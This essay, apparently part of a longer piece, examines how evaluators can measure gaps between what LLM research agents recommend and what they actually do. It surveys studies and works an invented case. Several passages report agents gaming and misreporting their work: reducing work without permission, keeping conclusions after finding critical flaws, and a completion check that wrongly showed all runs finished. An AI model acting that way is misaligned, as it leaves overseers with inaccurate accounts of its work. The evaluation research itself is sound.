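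How much agents appear to vary depends on how finely the evaluator labels their choices. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave agents the same task repeatedly. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, they scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order but 0.69 for giving those tools the same arguments. Research choices are often expressed in the arguments. For example, rerunning the baseline and tuning the new method may both call the same training script with different settings.

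Misreading an agent's answers can also make them seem to differ from its actions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions agents stated in their reasoning with the moves they then made, such as calling or raising. A program that searched the free text for the decision found a mismatch in 26.4% of cases for one model and 22.0% for another. The program often mistook an option the model had mentioned only in passing for the decision. When the prompt asked the models to state the decision after an explicit tag, the mismatch rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

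These agents nearly always made the move they had just announced. There could still be a gap between forks, because an agent left alone may never announce a decision.

### Experiments on knowing and doing

Researchers first measured the gap in simple games where they could calculate the best move. In April 2025, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma2 27B on bandit problems. The model faces several buttons that pay random rewards and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard method, called UCB, gives each button $a$ a score of the form

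$$\bar r_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average reward, $N_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, $t$ is the total number of presses and $c$ sets how much to explore. Buttons with few presses get a bonus.

The prompt told the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

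Gemma2 is now an old and small model, and training it with rewards for good play narrowed the gap. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. It mostly had trouble trying new options rather than choosing between those it had already explored.

A bandit experiment shows that a model ignored its own calculation, but in longer tasks it is harder to tell whether an agent
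 misunderstood the situation or understood it and failed to act. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated import business that an agent runs for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and supplier trouble, affect the business's costs. Each week the agent reads a dashboard of imperfect signs of these conditions, writes down what it thinks is happening and places an order.

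Deb and Krishnan compare the agent with a reference policy that reads the same dashboard. The policy calculates how likely each hidden condition is, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the order with the lowest expected cost. If the policy could see the hidden conditions directly, its advantage would mix what the agent didn't know with what it failed to do. The agent's skill score is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{floor}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{floor}} - C_{\text{ref}}}$$

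where the $C$s are total costs and the floor is a simple rule that restocks to a fixed level and ignores the signs of trouble. In one game the floor cost \$9,101, the reference \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539, for a skill of 0.26. Sonnet's decisions thus cost \$1,607 more than those of a policy with the same information.

The four models, which Deb and Krishnan ran in July 2026, noticed trouble about equally well but differed greatly in what they did about it:

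| Model | Periods of trouble it named | Average skill | Weeks it ran out of stock after naming a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

Two models did worse than a rule that ignores every warning. Some failures were overreactions. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek correctly named the problem, then ordered 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, although customers bought only about 20 a week. GPT-5.4 more often did too little. In 87% of the games with a spike in shipping prices, it never used its option to lock in a rate.

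The last column is a poor measure of the gap. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it named the problem than in weeks when it missed it, because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause a shortage. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

A model can also identify a problem without knowing the best response. The reference policy had exact figures for how long each kind of problem tends to last, while the models had only a description in words. In one game, Sonnet recognized that the port was congested, counted the 104 units stuck behind it as stock on the way, and explained that ordering more would be a mistake. It then ordered nothing, which was consistent with its explanation but wrong. A quiz about what was happening would have shown a gap between Sonnet's answer and its action, but a quiz about what to order would not.

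In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested something closer to a stated choice by measuring how three open models carried out plans they had written themselves. The agent had the plan in its context but chose its actions one at a time, as usual. On household, web and coding tasks, it completed all the planned steps in order in about 22% to 45% of runs, except for one combination of model and task, where the figure was only 12%. On a fourth set of tasks, the figure was 42% to 68%.

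This test is strict because one skipped step fails the whole plan. An agent that carries out each step 80% of the time would complete 41% of four-step plans and 26% of six-step plans, even though it is equally faithful to both. Agreement between the checking program and human annotators was only modest, as was agreement among the annotators. An agent that skips a step may also have learned that the step was unnecessary.

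Still, changing how the agent executed its plans made a large difference. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48% to 92% when software built the plan's structure into the run. That version had an advantage because it tried several plans and kept the best result, but another version without this advantage reached 84%. Oota and colleagues found that a model judge's rating of a plan was a very weak predictor of whether the plan would succeed.

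In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple programs to read a model's belief about its opponent from its internal activations. In repeated two-player games, the best response to that belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. But writing the belief into the prompt didn't reliably improve the results, so reminding an agent of what it knows may not be enough to improve its actions.

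More reasoning seems to help. In their grid experiment, Okcu and colleagues estimated how much value a model lost by not choosing the best move under its own beliefs. The loss was 0.47 when they forced the model to move immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The beliefs they could read from its activations became less precise as it reasoned, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't explain the improvement.

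### From games to research

These experiments make it plausible that a research agent could recommend one step and take another, but their percentages are weak evidence of how often it would. Researchers can calculate the best move in a bandit problem or a grid but not in a research project, so an evaluator first has to show that the answer was better than the action.

The gap between answers and actions could be larger in research, where an agent may work for hours without anything prompting it to consider a decision. Deb and Krishnan's agents had to write down their view of the situation every week before they could continue. The gap could also be smaller, because mistakes in research can be easier to correct. An agent that starts a draft too early can still run the missing experiment, but a shop that runs out of stock loses the sale.

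An evaluator should compare a research agent only with a person or program that has the same information, and should also count excessive caution as a failure.

### What research agents propose and what they do

The closest case from research itself is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who call their method a shadow evaluation. One of the two research questions was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data differ from the data it was built for.

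The researchers who rejected the agents' papers still found the agents' proposed directions reasonable, interesting, and close to their own early approaches. The logs show that the agents did little work on those directions after proposing them.

The persona agent stopped exploring after five hours. It had planned to compare three methods, but it quickly tested one, saw some basic positive results and dropped the other two without trying them. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

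The agents even had this criticism in writing. Each could send its paper to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished document, much like a quiz on a separate fork. One such review pointed out that failure with six hand-made measures doesn't prove that nothing would work. The reviewing agents never recommended acceptance. The working agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. (Since both papers were poor, nobody can tell whether the reviewing agents would have recognized a good one.)

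One objection is that a better scaffold, the software that manages an agent's tools, memory and schedule, might have prevented the difference between the agents' answers and their actions. A reader commenting on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' summary on AI as Normal Technology, argues that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. Some evidence supports this. A software bug reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's 5 times, and the agents lost some context with each reset. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent with no good result couldn't simply report that it had failed.

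Kirgis and colleagues reply that the two runs failed in the same way despite having different numbers of resets. They also repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw most of the same problems. But this agent used up its model budget in just over two days, whereas the earlier agents had spent too little, and the researchers had put less work into adapting its scaffold. One more run can't settle the objection, which is a good reason not to blame the model alone, but the results still describe what those combinations of model and scaffold did when left to work on their own.

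The study doesn't directly measure the gap between what the agent knows and what it does, because proposing a good direction at the start and dropping it after a failed test are different decisions. An agent could be good at one and bad at the other. To measure the gap, an evaluator would have to restore the persona run at hour five and ask several copies whether to stop exploring.

Larger studies suggest that agents often recognize a problem and carry on anyway. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 research tasks each, which included a review of the agent's own work. According to a model judge with access to the code and logs, the agent found a critical flaw and still reported its conclusion unchanged in 82.5% of the 800 runs. The judge generally agreed well with human experts, but Fei and colleagues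 treat such labels as less certain. Because the task prompted the review, the figure also doesn't show how often agents would have looked for a flaw on their own.

One case shows how hard it is to identify why an agent's answer and action differ. The agent had to solve six related problems, and its score was its average improvement over a reference solution. It scored −12.1 on one problem, which it correctly identified in its log as the dominant weakness. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent spent the rest of its effort raising its score on another problem from +0.38 to +0.79. That added about 0.07 to the average, while removing a tenth of the deficit on the first problem would have added 0.2.

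Fei and colleagues count this as misallocated effort. But after the failed attempt, the agent had concluded that there was too little data to do much better. If that was true, moving on was sensible. The evaluator could check by having several copies of the agent keep working on the hard problem.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested newer agents on 15 studies that scientists had proposed as follow-ups to their own papers. They closely read the records of 64 runs. In 34 of them, the agent recognized that it hadn't met a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the work without permission.

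An agent can also fail to carry out a plan without deciding to drop it. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings. It then built its completion check from the same script, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished although four planned runs were missing. If asked, the agent would probably have said it was going to run them all.

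### Finding the cause

An evaluator who finds a difference between answers and actions can test the likely causes on new forks. The cheap checks should come first.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Collect more answers and actions, and compare their rates | The difference shrinks toward zero |
| The quiz itself | Let some copies continue after the quiz | They act differently from undisturbed copies |
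| A missing option | Ask without a list | The agent names an unlisted step, and takes it when left alone |
| Lost context | Find out which facts were still in the context when the agent committed, and restore any that had gone | More copies take the step named in the quiz |
| Preference for the easy step | Provide a ready-made script for every option | More copies take the step that used to be laborious |
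| Inability to implement | Order the agent to carry out the step it named | It tries and fails |
| Justified revision | Repeat the quiz with the evidence the agent found later | The answer changes to match the action |

Some of these checks can mislead. Giving the agent a script only for the rerun would hint that the evaluator wants a rerun, so the agent needs a script for each option. Restoring facts can also act as a hint, so some copies should get an equally long reminder of something irrelevant. Both forks start with the same text, so lost context can explain a difference between them only if the agent works long enough before committing that its software shortens or summarizes that text.

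Wang and colleagues found that their models tended to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks, which gives some support to the easy-step explanation. But choosing the easy step may also be a reasonable way to save money, so the evaluator still has to show that the harder step was worth its cost.

An agent can also have the decisive evidence without working out what it implies. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), scientific agents could interpret a single piece of evidence and revise their views. They could also find the decisive observation in a long record once they were told what each competing explanation predicted, but they couldn't work out those predictions themselves. A quiz that mentions "noise between seeds" may supply this missing step and make the agent seem to have known more during the run than it did. Quiz questions should therefore contain only what the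 agent had already written or read.

A difference caused by chance, the quiz or a missing option is a measurement error. The agent may also have lost context that it had when it answered, or lack the tools or skill to run the experiment. If it has found new evidence, it may be right to act differently. The evaluator should call the difference a knowing-doing gap only when the agent still has the relevant information, can carry out the better step and has no good reason to depart from its answer.

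### The checks applied to the two-point gain

Suppose that the agent in the invented case makes these choices on 100 forks of each kind:

| | Rerun | Tune | Write up | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a quiz with the three options | 80 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Actions when undisturbed | 30 | 12 | 53 | 5 |

An answer and an action picked at random from these agree 30% of the time, but even two undisturbed copies agree only 39% of the time, because the agent's actions vary so much. The 50-point difference in reruns is much better evidence of a problem than the 30% agreement rate.

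The evaluator then runs the other checks, each on 100 new forks:

| Check | Copies that name or carry out the rerun |
|---|---|
| Open question with no list | 76 name it |
| Left to continue after the quiz | 55 carry it out |
| Missing facts restored | 33 carry it out |
| Scripts provided for all three options | 50 carry it out |
| Ordered to rerun | 94 carry it out |

The agent names the rerun almost as often when it isn't given a list of options, so the list doesn't explain why its answer and action differ. The agent is also able to do the work, since 94 copies succeed when ordered to. Restoring lost facts raises the rate by only 3 percentage points from the 30% seen in undisturbed copies, which is well within chance.

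Reruns rise by 25 points after the quiz, which suggests that the agent often doesn't consider a rerun unless something prompts it. Having the scripts raises reruns by 20 points, give or take 13, so the effort involved probably matters too. The two effects can't simply be added to explain 45 points, because the quiz and the scripts may change the behavior of many of the same copies of the agent.

The evaluator also reads the 53 runs that ended in a write-up. In six of them, the agent had found a colleague's records of a hundred earlier runs of each method, in which the gain held up. When other copies of the agent see those records before the quiz, most also recommend writing up the result. Those six write-ups were justified, but the other 47 were not, because the agent had seen no new evidence that made a result from a single seed more convincing.

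Finally, the evaluator can combine the two changes that helped by asking the question and providing the scripts on the same forks. If 78 of 100 copies then rerun the experiment, the agent acts on its judgment almost as often as it states it, and its owner can build both changes into the scaffold. If the number stays near 55, something else is keeping the agent from acting on its judgment. The instruction to produce a paper may be the cause, which the evaluator can test by removing it on another set of forks.
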